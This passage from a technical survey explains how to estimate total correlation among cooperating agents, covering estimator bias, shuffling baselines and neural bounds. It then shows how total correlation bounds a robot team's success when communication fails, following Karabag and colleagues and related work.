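|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
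| 15 | 32,768 | 1.64 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 52.4 | 4.66 |

The formula is accurate up to ten robots and noticeably off at fifteen. At twenty, it gives a value above 13.2 nats, the maximum possible total correlation. The joint entropy estimated from N samples is at most ln N, which it reaches when every sample is different. That limit is 9.21 nats here, but twenty independent fair coins have a joint entropy of 13.86 nats. The estimated joint entropy is therefore at least 4.65 nats too low, which raises the estimated total correlation by the same amount even though the coins are independent.

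When the formula is accurate, the researcher can subtract its value from the estimate. For the two valleys, this lowers the estimate by 0.0005 nats, or 0.0007 bits, which is negligible compared with its standard error. Bâ proves that the correction leaves the variance unchanged in large samples, so the same interval remains valid. Correcting beyond first order is difficult because the later terms contain the unknown probabilities, as *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) notes.

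*Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) shows that estimating entropy by counting outcomes needs many more samples than there are possible outcomes. Its error bound for the corrected estimate applies when there are at least 15 samples per possible outcome. With 10,000 samples, that allows nine agents with two actions each or four agents with five. Better estimators do about as well with n samples as counting does with n ln n. At 10,000 samples, this is equivalent to having about nine times as many, enough for roughly three more two-action agents.

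*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) measured the correction on neural networks. It averaged 0.114 bits when there were fewer than 0.05 distinct patterns per sample. Outside the safe range, above 0.3 patterns per sample, it averaged 3.739 bits and produced negative estimates of mutual information, though the true value can't be negative. Some more elaborate corrections also failed there, but their errors were less obvious.

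K should count only joint actions that can occur. In the team where exactly one of three robots goes, only three of the eight combinations are possible, so the bias is (2 − 3)/(2N), which is slightly negative. A researcher who doesn't know the rule can use the number of combinations that appear in the log, as *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) does. According to the same paper, another option is to add a small artificial count to every combination, but a badly chosen amount can make the estimate worse than plain counting.

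Conditioning on the joint state multiplies the bias by the number of states. A state that occurs in a fraction p(s) of the N samples has only N × p(s) samples, so its bias is larger by a factor of 1/p(s). Averaging over states weights that bias by p(s), which cancels the factor, so each state contributes the full bias from the formula. With 100 states, the bias rises from 0.00005 to 0.005 nats for two robots. For ten robots it is about 5 nats, so 10,000 samples are far too few.

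### Permutation baselines

A researcher can also measure the bias from the log by shuffling each agent's column of records separately and recomputing the estimate. Shuffling keeps each agent's action frequencies but removes any link between the agents, so the average over a few hundred repetitions is the estimate to expect from independent agents at this sample size. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled estimates reach the original one, the agents are probably dependent. For dependence given the joint state, the researcher shuffles only among samples from the same state.

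Theory gives a similar threshold when there are many samples. Bâ connects the bias to Wilks' theorem, under which 2N times the estimate in nats follows a chi-square distribution if the agents are independent. For two independent robots with two actions each and 10,000 samples, only 5% of estimates should exceed 0.00019 nats.

Many researchers subtract the average estimate from shuffled data, which is the right correction for independent agents, but dependent agents can have a different bias. If three robots copy one coin, estimating total correlation from the counts in N joint observations gives a value about 1/N nats too low. The shuffled average is about 2/N nats, so subtracting it triples the error.

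That error is harmless, but a similar one can remove nearly all the dependence from the estimate for a large team. Suppose twenty robots follow the parity rule, so their true total correlation is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. With 10,000 samples, counting gives about 4.665 nats and the shuffled average is about 4.658, so the adjusted estimate is 0.007 nats, or 1% of the true value. Detecting dependence can take far less data than measuring it, and the permutation test would still usually detect it here, because repeated joint actions are twice as common under the parity rule as in the shuffled records.

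### Steps within an episode

All these calculations assume N independent samples, but successive steps of one episode are not independent. Suppose two robots each toss a separate coin at the start of an episode to decide whether to go or wait for all 100 steps. A log of 100 episodes has 10,000 rows but only 100 independent samples. The bias is therefore 0.005 nats, a hundred times what it would be with N = 10,000.

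Shuffling single steps makes this worse, because it compares the original log with shuffled logs whose 10,000 rows really are independent. The 5% threshold would be about 0.00019 nats, and the estimate for the two unrelated robots would exceed it in about 84% of studies.

The remedy is to shuffle whole episodes, pairing the first robot's record from one episode with the second robot's from another and keeping the order of steps within each record. To get a standard error, the researcher resamples whole episodes with replacement, recomputes the estimate for each sample, and takes the standard deviation of the estimates. Both methods assume the episodes are interchangeable. If the agents were still learning, the researcher should swap episodes only within short blocks of training time, as in the tests by Papadopoulos and Psannis.

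### The Gaussian formula

Speeds and positions don't have a fixed list of values to count. Sorting them into bins makes counting possible, but narrower bins increase K and the bias with it. The Gaussian formula, C = −½ ln det Σ, avoids bins by using only the correlation coefficients. If each agent has several measurements, such as a position and a speed, the formula becomes

C = ½ [ln det Σ₁ + … + ln det Σₙ − ln det Σ],

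where Σᵢ is the covariance matrix of agent i's own measurements and Σ is that of all measurements together.

The Gaussian formula needs little data because it has few quantities to estimate. For n independent agents with one measurement each, its bias is about n(n − 1)/(4N) nats, where N is the number of samples. With ten agents and 10,000 samples, the bias is about 0.002 nats. If each agent instead has two possible actions and total correlation is estimated by counting how often each combination occurs, the bias is about 0.051 nats. The Gaussian formula does require more samples than there are rows in the covariance matrix. Otherwise the determinant is zero and the estimate is infinite, unless the researcher first shrinks the correlations towards zero.

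The Gaussian formula misses any dependence that correlation coefficients do not capture. Suppose one robot turns left or right by a random angle, and another turns by the same angle but picks its direction with a separate coin flip. Their angles have zero correlation, so the formula gives zero, although each robot's angle determines the size of the other's. It also gives zero for the parity team. If each agent's measurement is Gaussian by itself, the formula may understate the dependence but never overstates it. With other data it can also overstate the dependence. For the robots that take different valleys in 90% of runs, it gives 0.737 bits instead of 0.531.

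Kernel methods avoid the Gaussian assumption. For each variable, *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional* builds a table of the similarity between every pair of samples and computes an entropy from the table's eigenvalues. It computes the joint entropy in the same way, from the entry-by-entry product of the tables. This entropy differs from Shannon entropy, and its value depends on how close two samples must be to count as similar, so estimates are comparable only if they were computed with the same settings.

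Nearest-neighbour methods estimate mutual information from the distances between samples. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) tested a version for mixed discrete and continuous data. The method was reasonably accurate for moderate mutual information, but became less accurate as the dependence and the number of dimensions grew. In very high dimensions, it overestimated a true value of only 0.5.

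### Lines and trees

Most of the available estimators handle two variables. Bai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Estimators*, use them for whole teams by splitting total correlation into mutual information terms. A line is the chain rule, which adds one agent at a time. A tree divides the team into two groups, then divides each group again until single agents remain. For four agents, the tree gives

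C = I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₃;X₄) + I(X₁,X₂;X₃,X₄).

The line and tree decompositions both write total correlation exactly as a sum of n − 1 mutual information terms. This lets a researcher use any two-variable estimator, including those for continuous data. The decompositions don't improve estimates made by counting, because the counted entropies cancel just as the true ones do, so the sum equals the direct estimate and has the same bias. If every term is a lower bound, so is the sum, and the same holds for upper bounds, but a sum that mixes the two is neither.

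The errors in the terms add up too. Chen (2023), in *Understanding the limitation of Total Correlation Estimation Based on Mutual Information Bounds*, tested four neural estimators on sets of four Gaussian variables whose true total correlation varied tenfold. The errors grew markedly as the true value rose. Chen then trained a neural network to correct the estimates, which it did well, but only on Gaussian data like its training data.

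Changing the order of the agents, or switching from a line to a tree, does not change the true total correlation. If either changes the estimate by much more than its standard error, at least one of the terms is unreliable.

### Neural bounds

Another group of estimators trains a neural network to tell real joint behaviour from shuffled behaviour. They rest on the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which holds for any bounded function f:

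D(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[f] − ln E_Q[e^f].

E_P and E_Q are averages over P and Q. For total correlation, P is the agents' joint distribution and Q is the product of their separate distributions. The rows of the log are samples from P, and shuffling each agent's column separately gives samples from Q. The network computes f, and training adjusts the network to make the right-hand side as large as possible.

For the robots that always take different valleys, let f be 0 when the valleys differ and −c when they match. The valleys differ in every real run, so the first average is 0. They differ in half the shuffled runs, so the bound is −ln(½ + ½e⁻ᶜ). This is 0 for c = 0, 0.566 nats for c = 2 and 0.686 nats for c = 5, and it approaches the true value of 0.693 nats as c grows.

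Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE) applies this method to two variables. *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (Yu, Wu et al., 2026) extends it to any number of variables, so that a single network estimates total correlation directly. Designers also use similar bounds as training rewards, as a later section describes.

The formula is a lower bound on total correlation, but an estimate of it from samples can exceed the total correlation. The average of e^f can depend almost entirely on rare combinations, and if the shuffled sample doesn't contain them, the estimate is too high. A network can also memorise the episodes it is trained on, so the researcher should compute the bound on others.

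### How much a log can certify

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that the problem goes beyond neural networks. Suppose a method takes N independent samples and returns a number that is below the true mutual information with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution. With at least 50 samples, that number will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. For 10,000 samples, this limit is 23.4 nats, or 33.8 bits.

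If a variable has an enormous number of rare outcomes, a small log of N observations will usually contain each of them at most once. A variable with only a few times N² outcomes can produce a log that looks the same, but its entropy is only about 2 ln N plus a constant. A safe method must allow for this second possibility, and because mutual information cannot exceed entropy, the method cannot guarantee that the mutual information is any higher than that.

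This limit on how much mutual information can be certified from a given number of episodes rarely matters for single decisions. Two robots that each choose among five moves share at most 2.3 bits per step. But over 100 steps their trajectories could share 232 bits, and certifying that much would take nearly 10³⁴ episodes. When the dependencies between agents form a line or a tree, the limit applies to each mutual information term in the total correlation.

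The theorem contradicts a claim in the 2018 paper that introduced MINE, that a manageable number of samples is enough for accurate estimates. McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to a misapplied inequality. They also stress that their limit applies only to guarantees made without assumptions about the distribution. A researcher who knows the agents' policies and their environment can instead compute the entropies from those, as in the next section.

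McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information with two models. One predicts the second agent's action without any information about the first agent, and the other predicts it from the first agent's action. The estimate is the first model's average log loss minus the second's. For the robots that differ in 90% of runs, perfect models have losses of 1 and 0.469 bits, which gives the correct 0.531 bits. If the second model wrongly assumes 80%, its loss rises to 0.522 bits and the estimate falls to 0.478 bits.

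The estimate is the first loss minus the second, and either loss can be too high, so the estimate can err in both directions. But if each agent has only a few actions, counting gives the first entropy accurately, and only the second loss is likely to be too high. The estimate will then tend to be too low when the losses are measured on new episodes. In synthetic tests by McAllester and Stratos, this approach outperformed the neural lower bounds. It also gives the total correlation of a team, which is the sum of the mutual information between each agent and all the agents before it, taken in any fixed order.

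### Total correlation in language-model workflows

In 2026 a group at Sakana AI and UC Berkeley used the Gaussian formula with shuffling in two studies of language-model teams. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote the text that organises a team. This text has four components: each agent's role, its instructions, its "contract" (what it must report to others) and the "hops" (the order of work). The variables are these four components, not the agents, so the results don't measure the dependence between the agents' behaviour.

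The researchers converted each text into a vector, reduced it to ten dimensions and applied the Gaussian formula to the four components. They then subtracted the same estimate computed on shuffled records. Over four rounds on 30 research tasks, the adjusted total correlation fell from 6.66 to 5.81 nats. Every component refers to the same task, so they also subtracted the average vector for each task, which reduced the figures to 4.84 and 3.63 nats. This second calculation covers only three components, because the hops are the same for all agents on a task and drop out.

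A later study, *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), shows how large the bias can be. It had 43 to 51 rows, one per agent, for vectors with 40 dimensions in all. At the first measurement the raw estimate was 11.82 nats, and subtracting the shuffled baseline reduced it to 5.76, so unrelated texts would have scored about half the raw figure. A bias of roughly this size is expected, because the formula needs 600 covariances between components, and a first-order calculation with 43 rows gives a bias of about 7 nats.

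The remaining half is uncertain too. The rows came from only eight or nine tasks, and agents in the same workflow share a task description and a set of hops. Shuffling single rows breaks up these groups, so the baseline is probably too low, as it is for shuffled steps within an episode. The adjusted figure fell by only 0.15 nats during the study. After subtracting task averages, one text-to-vector model showed a fall from 3.11 to 2.83 nats and the other a rise from 2.39 to 2.57. The paper describes the figures as descriptive text statistics and notes that the rows are not independent.

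Both studies also interpret a fall in total correlation as a fall in redundancy. Total correlation includes synergy too, so we can't tell from the figures alone which of the two fell.

### Choosing an estimator

The number of joint actions relative to the number of independent samples matters more than the size of the team alone.

| Recorded behaviour | Estimator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Few actions, at least 15 independent samples per possible joint action | Counting with the first-order correction | Overstates dependence if steps are treated as independent |
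| Few actions, but too many joint actions for the log | Prediction of each agent from the earlier ones, tested on new episodes | Understates dependence if the models are poor |
| Continuous and roughly Gaussian, including large teams | Gaussian formula | Misses dependence without correlation |
| Continuous but not Gaussian, with few dimensions | Nearest-neighbour estimates along a line or tree | Breaks down when dependence is strong |
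| Long trajectories or images, with many episodes | Difference of prediction errors, or a neural bound | Unreliable for high values |

By this rule, counting needs about 15,000 independent samples for a team of ten robots with two actions each. With 500 samples, prediction is the better choice. It helps to test the chosen method on simulated data with the same number of agents and episodes as the real log. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż et al., 2023) provides test distributions with known mutual information that are harder than the usual Gaussian ones, including some with rare extreme values. For teams, independent coin flips, copies and parity are easy to simulate and have known total correlation.

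Several signs point to a bad estimate:

- Most joint actions occur only once in the log, so the estimated joint entropy is close to ln N.
- The estimate is negative by more than its standard error, or exceeds the sum of the separate entropies minus the largest one.
- The shuffled average makes up a large part of the raw figure.
- The estimate keeps falling as the researcher adds episodes. First-order bias doubles when the data are halved, so twice the full-log estimate minus the average estimate from the two halves removes most of it. If this changes the result a lot, the log is too short.
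- A neural estimate varies widely between training runs, or is much higher on the training episodes than on new ones.

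## Predicting how a team performs when communication fails

A team whose plan relies on communication may lose contact halfway through a task. In 2022, Karabag and colleagues proved that the total correlation of the team's trajectories limits how far its success rate can then fall. They also used total correlation to compute plans that rely less on communication. Their method uses a model of the agents, so it doesn't require logged episodes.

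### The model

Each agent's next state depends only on its own current state and action, a property called independent dynamics. The probability of a joint move is therefore the product of the agents' separate probabilities. The agents affect each other only through the joint policy, which selects their actions, and through the task.

The task is a reach-avoid problem, in which the team must reach a target joint state without first entering a forbidden one. In the valley example, the target state has both robots at their destinations. The robots fail if they come too close to each other or either falls into a lake near the top valley. The team's performance is its probability of success.

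Each robot observes only its own location. To follow the joint policy, the robots share their locations at every step, draw one joint action for the resulting joint state, and each carry out their own part of it. Sharing locations and drawing a joint action both require communication.

### Imaginary play

Imaginary play lets a robot continue with simulated teammates when communication fails. All the robots do the following in parallel:

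1. Start from the last joint state and joint action that the team shared. If communication never worked, start from the initial positions, which every robot knows.
2. Draw a new position for each imaginary teammate from a model of how that teammate moves.
3. Combine these positions with the robot's own real position, and draw a joint action from the joint policy.
4. Carry out the robot's own part of that action, and assign the other parts to the imaginary teammates.
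5. Repeat from step 2. If communication returns, replace the imaginary positions with the real ones and choose jointly again.

Success still depends on where the real robots are.

In the example of the two robots that share a valley, the first slips at the entrance with probability 0.05, and the second waits one step longer when that happens. We assume they always succeed when they can communicate. Without communication, the second robot simulates the first and waits the extra step when the simulated robot slips. It still does so in 5% of runs, but independently of whether the first robot actually slips. If the robots collide whenever the first slips and the second doesn't wait, they fail in 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% of runs.

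### Why the divergence equals total correlation

Suppose communication is missing from the start, and consider a mixed team of the real first robot and its imaginary teammates. The joint policy selects the mixed team's actions, and each member moves according to its own transition probabilities. The same is true of the real team when it can communicate, so the two teams' trajectories have the same distribution. The first robot's real path is part of the mixed team's trajectory, so it has the same distribution p(x₁) as it did with communication. The same argument applies to every other robot and its own imaginary teammates.

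Since the robots exchange nothing and use independent randomness, their real paths are independent. The probability of any combination of paths is then p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ), and the KL divergence from play with communication to play without it is

D(full‖imaginary) = Σ p(x₁,…,xₙ) log [p(x₁,…,xₙ) / (p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ))] = C.

This is the definition of total correlation. The product of separate distributions, so far only a standard of comparison, here describes how the team actually behaves when it can't communicate.

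Suppose the robots normally use a shared coin toss to choose different valleys. Without communication, each robot tosses its own coin and simulates the other going to the opposite valley. They succeed half the time, and the divergence is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats.

Karabag and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most C if communication fails later or only now and then. This also holds if the failures depend on the robots' movements, for example when a mountain blocks the signal between them.

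### From divergence to success

Success is an event, meaning a set of trajectories. The largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any event is their total variation distance, TV. The success rate can't fall by more than this distance, and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits the distance in terms of the KL divergence. The inequality follows in four steps:

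1. Take the smaller of P and Q for each trajectory and add these values up. The sum is 1 − TV. The sum of the larger values is 1 + TV.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ√(PQ))² is at most the product of these two sums, which is 1 − TV².
3. The sum Σ√(PQ) is the average of √(Q/P) under P. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so ln Σ√(PQ) ≥ −½ D(P‖Q), and therefore (Σ√(PQ))² ≥ exp(−D(P‖Q)).
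4. Together, these give 1 − TV² ≥ exp(−D(P‖Q)), or TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−D(P‖Q))).

Write v for the success rate with communication and w for the rate under imaginary play. Because the divergence is at most C,

w ≥ v − √(1 − exp(−C)),

with C in nats.

### How loose the bound is

The table shows how far the success rate may fall under this bound and under two alternatives.

| Total correlation (nats) | √(1 − exp(−C)) | Pinsker, √(C/2) | 1 − exp(−C), if the team always succeeds with communication |
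|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.693 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The first bound loosens quickly, mainly because of the square root. When C is small, dividing it by 100 divides the allowed fall by only 10. A total correlation of just 0.01 nats allows a fall of 10 percentage points. With one shared coin toss, the bound allows a fall of 71 points, but the robots in the valleys lose only 50.

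Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(D/2), could replace its counterpart in the proof, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality (*On f-Divergences*, 2018). The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality becomes tighter at about 1.6 nats, according to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), so Pinsker's gives a better guarantee in every row of the table. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that Pinsker's inequality gives no information from 2 nats on, because it allows a distance of 1 or more.

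A third approach sorts the trajectories only into successes and failures. Merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence, so

v ln(v/w) + (1 − v) ln[(1 − v)/(1 − w)] ≤ C.

If the team always succeeds with communication, then v = 1 and the condition becomes w ≥ exp(−C). For the shared coin, this guarantees a success rate of 0.5, which is exactly what the robots achieve. For the robots that take different valleys in 90% of runs, v is 0.9 and C is 0.368 nats, and the original condition again guarantees 0.5, which is the correct rate. The first bound guarantees only 0.9 − 0.555 = 0.345. In these examples, the looseness comes entirely from the inequality, not from total correlation.

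In other cases, total correlation is a poor guide because it includes dependence that the task doesn't need. The robots with the slip have a total correlation of 0.199 nats. Their success rate could fall by up to 42 points under the first bound and 18 under the sharper one, but it actually falls by 4.75. When the second robot waits for no reason, its behaviour departs from the original pattern but does no harm. A low total correlation therefore shows that a plan is safe, but a plan with a high one may be safe too.

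The bounds also apply only to imaginary play, and a team that cannot communicate might do better with another strategy. The robots with the shared coin could agree in advance on a fixed assignment of valleys for when communication fails, and they would then always succeed. They could also carry the same stored list of coin tosses, so that both simulate the same toss. Neither precaution would let the second robot detect that the first has slipped.

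### Occasional dropouts

Suppose communication fails with probability q at each step, independently of the other steps. A step with communication adds nothing to the divergence, because the robots then choose exactly as the joint policy prescribes. A step without it adds, on average, no more than it would if the robots had never communicated. Since only a fraction q of steps lack communication on average, the divergence is at most qC, and the success rate is at least

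v − √(1 − exp(−qC)).

With one shared coin toss and a dropout rate of 10%, the permitted loss is 0.26 instead of 0.71.

Karabag and colleagues add a second guarantee, which doesn't involve total correlation:

v(1 − q)^(ℓ/v).

Here ℓ is the average number of steps until the team has succeeded or can no longer succeed. The formula counts only runs in which communication never fails. A successful run of L steps has no dropouts with probability (1 − q)^L, and successful runs last at most ℓ/v steps on average. For a team with a success rate of 0.99 and an average of 20 steps, the guarantee is 0.81 at a dropout rate of 1% but only 0.12 at 10%. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for short tasks with rare dropouts.

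The team can rely on whichever guarantee is higher. If communication fails with probability p at each step and never returns, the second formula still holds with p in place of q. In the first formula, C replaces qC, because a team that loses communication early spends nearly the whole episode without it.

### Computing a minimum-dependency policy

A designer could use these bounds to check an existing policy. Karabag and colleagues instead search for a policy that does the task well and keeps total correlation low. Maximising the guaranteed success rate directly is too complicated, so they maximise

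v − δℓ − βC̄.

C̄ is an upper bound on the total correlation, and δ and β are positive weights. In the valley example, with β = 0.4 and length ignored, the shared coin scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.723. A fixed assignment scores 1, and separate coins score 0.5.

The optimisation program works with occupancy measures x(s,a), the expected number of times per episode that the team takes joint action a in joint state s. For each state, the expected number of departures must equal the expected number of arrivals, plus one if it is the starting state. The success rate is the sum of each x(s,a) times the probability that the action leads directly to a target. The average episode length is the sum of all the x(s,a). Both are linear in x, which makes them easy to optimise.

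The program then converts the solution into a policy by dividing each x(s,a) by the total for state s. If the team expects to visit a junction 0.8 times per episode and to turn left there 0.6 times, the policy turns left with probability 0.75.

The joint entropy of the trajectories can also be written exactly in terms of occupancy measures. Each visit to a state adds the uncertainty about which action the team chooses and where that action leads. The entropy of a single robot's path has no such formula, because the robot's actions depend on teammates whose positions don't appear in its path.

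To get around this, Karabag and colleagues replace each robot with a memoryless substitute. The substitute chooses actions based only on its own current state, but on average it takes each action in each of its states as often as the real robot does. Its path has at least as much entropy as the real robot's, so C̄ is at least as large as C. Reducing C̄ therefore limits how large C can be, whereas C could still be large after reducing a lower bound.

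C̄ can penalise plans that need no communication. Suppose a robot passes the same cell twice in every run. The first time it turns left, which leads back to the cell, and the second time it turns right. Its path has zero entropy, but its occupancy measures count one left turn and one right turn. The memoryless substitute therefore turns left or right with equal probability on each visit. It visits the cell twice on average, and its path has an entropy of 2 bits. If the teammates are also fully predictable, the total correlation is zero while C̄ is at least 2 bits. The program therefore tends to select routes on which a robot always does the same thing in the same place.

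### Why the search may miss the best policy

Suppose the first robot takes the top valley and the second the bottom one with probability p, and the reverse with probability 1 − p. The total correlation is then the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and highest at p = ½. The objective therefore has two peaks, one for each fixed assignment, with a dip between them.

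In the general problem, the joint entropy is a concave function of the occupancy measures, while the separate entropies are subtracted, which makes their contribution convex. Karabag and colleagues use the concave-convex procedure, which replaces the convex part with a linear approximation at the current policy, solves the resulting easier problem, and repeats.

In the valley example, each round squares the odds of the favoured assignment. If p starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.69, 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998 over four rounds. If p starts at 0.4, the procedure settles on the reverse assignment, and if p starts at ½, it stays there.

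It doesn't matter which peak the search reaches if both assignments are equally good. But suppose one succeeds in 99% of runs and the other in 97%. With β = 0.4, the procedure will settle on the worse assignment if the starting policy gives that assignment a probability above about 51%. The procedure guarantees only a local optimum, so a designer should run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

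### The two-robot test

Karabag and colleagues tested the method on the valley task with δ = 0.01 and β = 0.4. Their baseline policy maximises the success rate when communication always works. They estimated success rates by simulating runs.

| | Minimum-dependency policy | Baseline policy |
|---|---|---|
| Route | One robot through each valley | Both through the bottom valley, taking turns |
| Total correlation | 2.44 | 13.817 |
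| Success with communication | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Success without communication | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The bottom valley is shorter for both robots and avoids the lake, but they can take turns safely only if each knows where the other is. The minimum-dependency policy sends one robot through the riskier top valley. Its success rate is 2 percentage points lower than the baseline's when communication works and 15 points higher when it doesn't. When communication dropped out at random, the baseline's success rate began to fall significantly once the dropout rate exceeded about 0.4, while the minimum-dependency policy's stayed constant.

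The paper describes the difference in total correlation in two incompatible ways. The abstract puts the minimum-dependency policy's total correlation at one fifth of the baseline's, while the results section describes it as "three orders of magnitude smaller". The graph in the proceedings version shows values of 2.44 and 13.817, a ratio of 1 to 5.7, so the abstract is roughly right and the results section is wrong.

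The next table compares the guarantee from total correlation with the test results, taking the printed figures to be in nats.

| Dropout rate | Guaranteed success, minimum-dependency | Guaranteed success, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0 |

The guarantees rank the two policies correctly, but they are far too low to predict performance. Without communication, the minimum-dependency policy succeeded in 97% of runs, while the guarantee was 1%. The sharper condition, based only on successes and failures, guarantees 7%.

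The figure of 2.44 may overstate the policy's total correlation. The paper has no formula for the exact value, so the graph probably shows the upper bound C̄. That would help explain why a policy with a seemingly large total correlation lost nothing when communication failed.

### Larger teams

The program favors fixed conventions more strongly when there are more robots. Suppose three robots have to circle an obstacle in the same direction to avoid colliding. If they toss a shared coin for the direction, their total correlation is at least 2 bits (1.386 nats), which adds a penalty of at least 0.55 to the objective when β = 0.4. If they always go counter-clockwise, the direction adds no penalty, so the program can arrive at this convention without anyone prescribing it.

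*Differential Privacy in Cooperative Multiagent Planning* (Chen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, applied the method to a task involving four computer servers. Each server is working normally, in need of repair, under repair or offline. The team must get all four working normally without ever having more than two offline or more than two under repair.

With accurate communication, both policies succeeded almost every time, but the baseline took 30 to 40 steps on average and the minimum-dependency policy took 3 to 6. The baseline makes servers wait for particular joint states before they act, while the minimum-dependency policy has them act quickly at a small risk. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of total correlation because the minimum-dependency policy was also penalised for length, unlike the baseline.

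Chen and colleagues point out that some tasks may have no policy that is both highly independent and successful. A total correlation that stays high after optimisation could then be a useful warning. But the search finds only local optima, so a high value might also mean the search missed a better policy.

### Scaling

The optimisation program needs a variable for every combination of a joint state and a joint action, so the number of variables grows exponentially with the size of the team. The two-robot test had 15,625 variables. With five actions per robot, this corresponds to 25 cells per robot, since (25 × 5)² = 15,625. A third robot on the same grid would raise the number to about 2 million, and a fourth to 244 million. The four-server problem is manageable only because each server has four states and two actions, which gives (4 × 2)⁴ = 4,096 variables.

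Soudijani and Dimitrova use imaginary play and a bound of the same form, but their program also chooses which robots may communicate. Their three-robot problems had between 62,581 and 164,581 variables and took from a few minutes to three hours on a laptop. The smallest problem took minutes, while another with only 375 more variables took an hour. In the slower one, a failed move could send a robot to any neighbouring cell, and they note that the time also depends on how many transitions are possible.

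To address the scaling problem, Karabag and colleagues propose simplified versions of the joint state space, and Soudijani and Dimitrova propose improving the policies of a few agents at a time, but neither group has solved the problem.

### A known model and independent dynamics

Imaginary play requires every robot to know the joint policy and how its teammates move. If a robot's model is wrong, its own path no longer keeps the distribution it had with communication. Let q(xᵢ) be the new distribution of agent i's path. If the agents still act independently, Austin's identity for independent substitutes applies to the whole team, and the divergence becomes

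C + D(p(x₁)‖q(x₁)) + … + D(p(xₙ)‖q(xₙ)).

Suppose the second robot believes that the first slips in 20% of runs instead of 5%. It then waits in 20% of runs, which adds 0.094 nats to the divergence. This lowers the guaranteed success rate, but collisions fall from 4.75% to 4% of runs because extra waiting is harmless. If the second robot instead believes that the first never slips, it never waits. The divergence is then infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, although collisions rise only to 5%. The effect of a wrong model on performance thus depends on which mistakes lead to failure in the task, and the divergence doesn't measure that.

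The method assumes independent dynamics, which restricts it to certain tasks. Collisions fit the model because they end the task in failure, so it doesn't matter how the robots would move afterwards. The model doesn't fit two robots that push a box together, or robots that can block each other's path and carry on. In both cases, a robot's next position depends on what its teammates actually do, and simulated teammates can't reproduce this.

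A gust of wind that hits the whole fleet also violates the assumption, because it makes the robots' paths dependent even without communication. Total correlation includes this dependence, so it no longer equals the divergence between play with and without communication.

The method also assumes that all the robots learn at the same moment whether communication is working. The bounds don't cover cases where one robot receives a message and another doesn't. The first may then carry out its part of a joint action while the second follows its own simulation.

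## Measuring dependence when communication is limited or noisy

The guarantees in the previous section assume that communication either works for the whole team or fails for all of it. In practice, a few agents may still be able to communicate, or messages may arrive but be inaccurate. In these cases, the team's total correlation is not enough to predict how much performance will suffer.

Suppose robots 1 and 2 use a shared coin toss to split up between two valleys, and robot 3 works alone. The total correlation of this plan is 1 bit. If only the radio channel between robots 1 and 2 still works, the team can carry out the plan. If only the channel between robots 2 and 3 works, robots 1 and 2 end up in the same valley half the time. The plan's total correlation is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which channel the team needs.

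### A cost for the dependence that communication does not cover

Soudijani and Dimitrova replace total correlation with a cost that takes the working channels into account. In their model, each agent's state has a public part, which its teammates always know, and a local part, which it has to send. On a grid, the public part can be the region a robot is in and the local part its exact cell. At most K agents may exchange local states at any one time. Each step then has four stages:

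1. All the robots share their regions.
2. A communication policy picks a group of K robots based on the regions alone. If it used exact cells, the robots would have to share those just to find out who may share them.
3. The robots in the group tell each other their cells and draw a joint action together.
4. Every other robot acts by imaginary play, with simulated cells for its teammates.

The cost treats the group as a single agent. Let a "move" be an action together with the cell it leads to. For one step, the cost is

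H(group's moves | regions, group's cells) + Σ H(agent i's move | regions, agent i's cell) − H(all moves | all cells),

where the sum covers the agents outside the group. The terms before the minus sign measure how uncertain the moves are given what the group knows and what each remaining agent knows. The last term is the uncertainty that would remain even if everyone knew everything. The difference is therefore the dependence that only the missing messages could support. To get the full cost D, one averages over the situations that occur and the groups that the policy picks, then adds up the steps.

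If K equals the size of the team, the group includes everyone and the formula equals zero. If K is 0, there is no group, and the formula becomes the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, which Soudijani and Dimitrova note is total correlation. Strictly, it equals the total correlation of the trajectories only if the regions reveal nothing about the agents' positions and each agent's current cell predicts its next move as well as its whole history does. For example, if every region were a single cell, the robots would always know each other's positions. Reacting to a teammate would then add nothing to the formula's value, although it can still add to the total correlation of the trajectories.

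For a single decision with a fixed group and uninformative regions, the cost simplifies to

D = C(whole team) − C(group).

In the example with one channel, D is 1 − 1 = 0 bits if robots 1 and 2 have the channel and 1 − 0 = 1 bit if robots 2 and 3 have it.

The performance bound has the same form as the one for total correlation. If v is the success rate with full communication, the rate w under the restriction satisfies

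w ≥ v − √(1 − exp(−D)),

with D in nats. The bound is just as loose as before when D is positive, but a policy with zero cost loses nothing.

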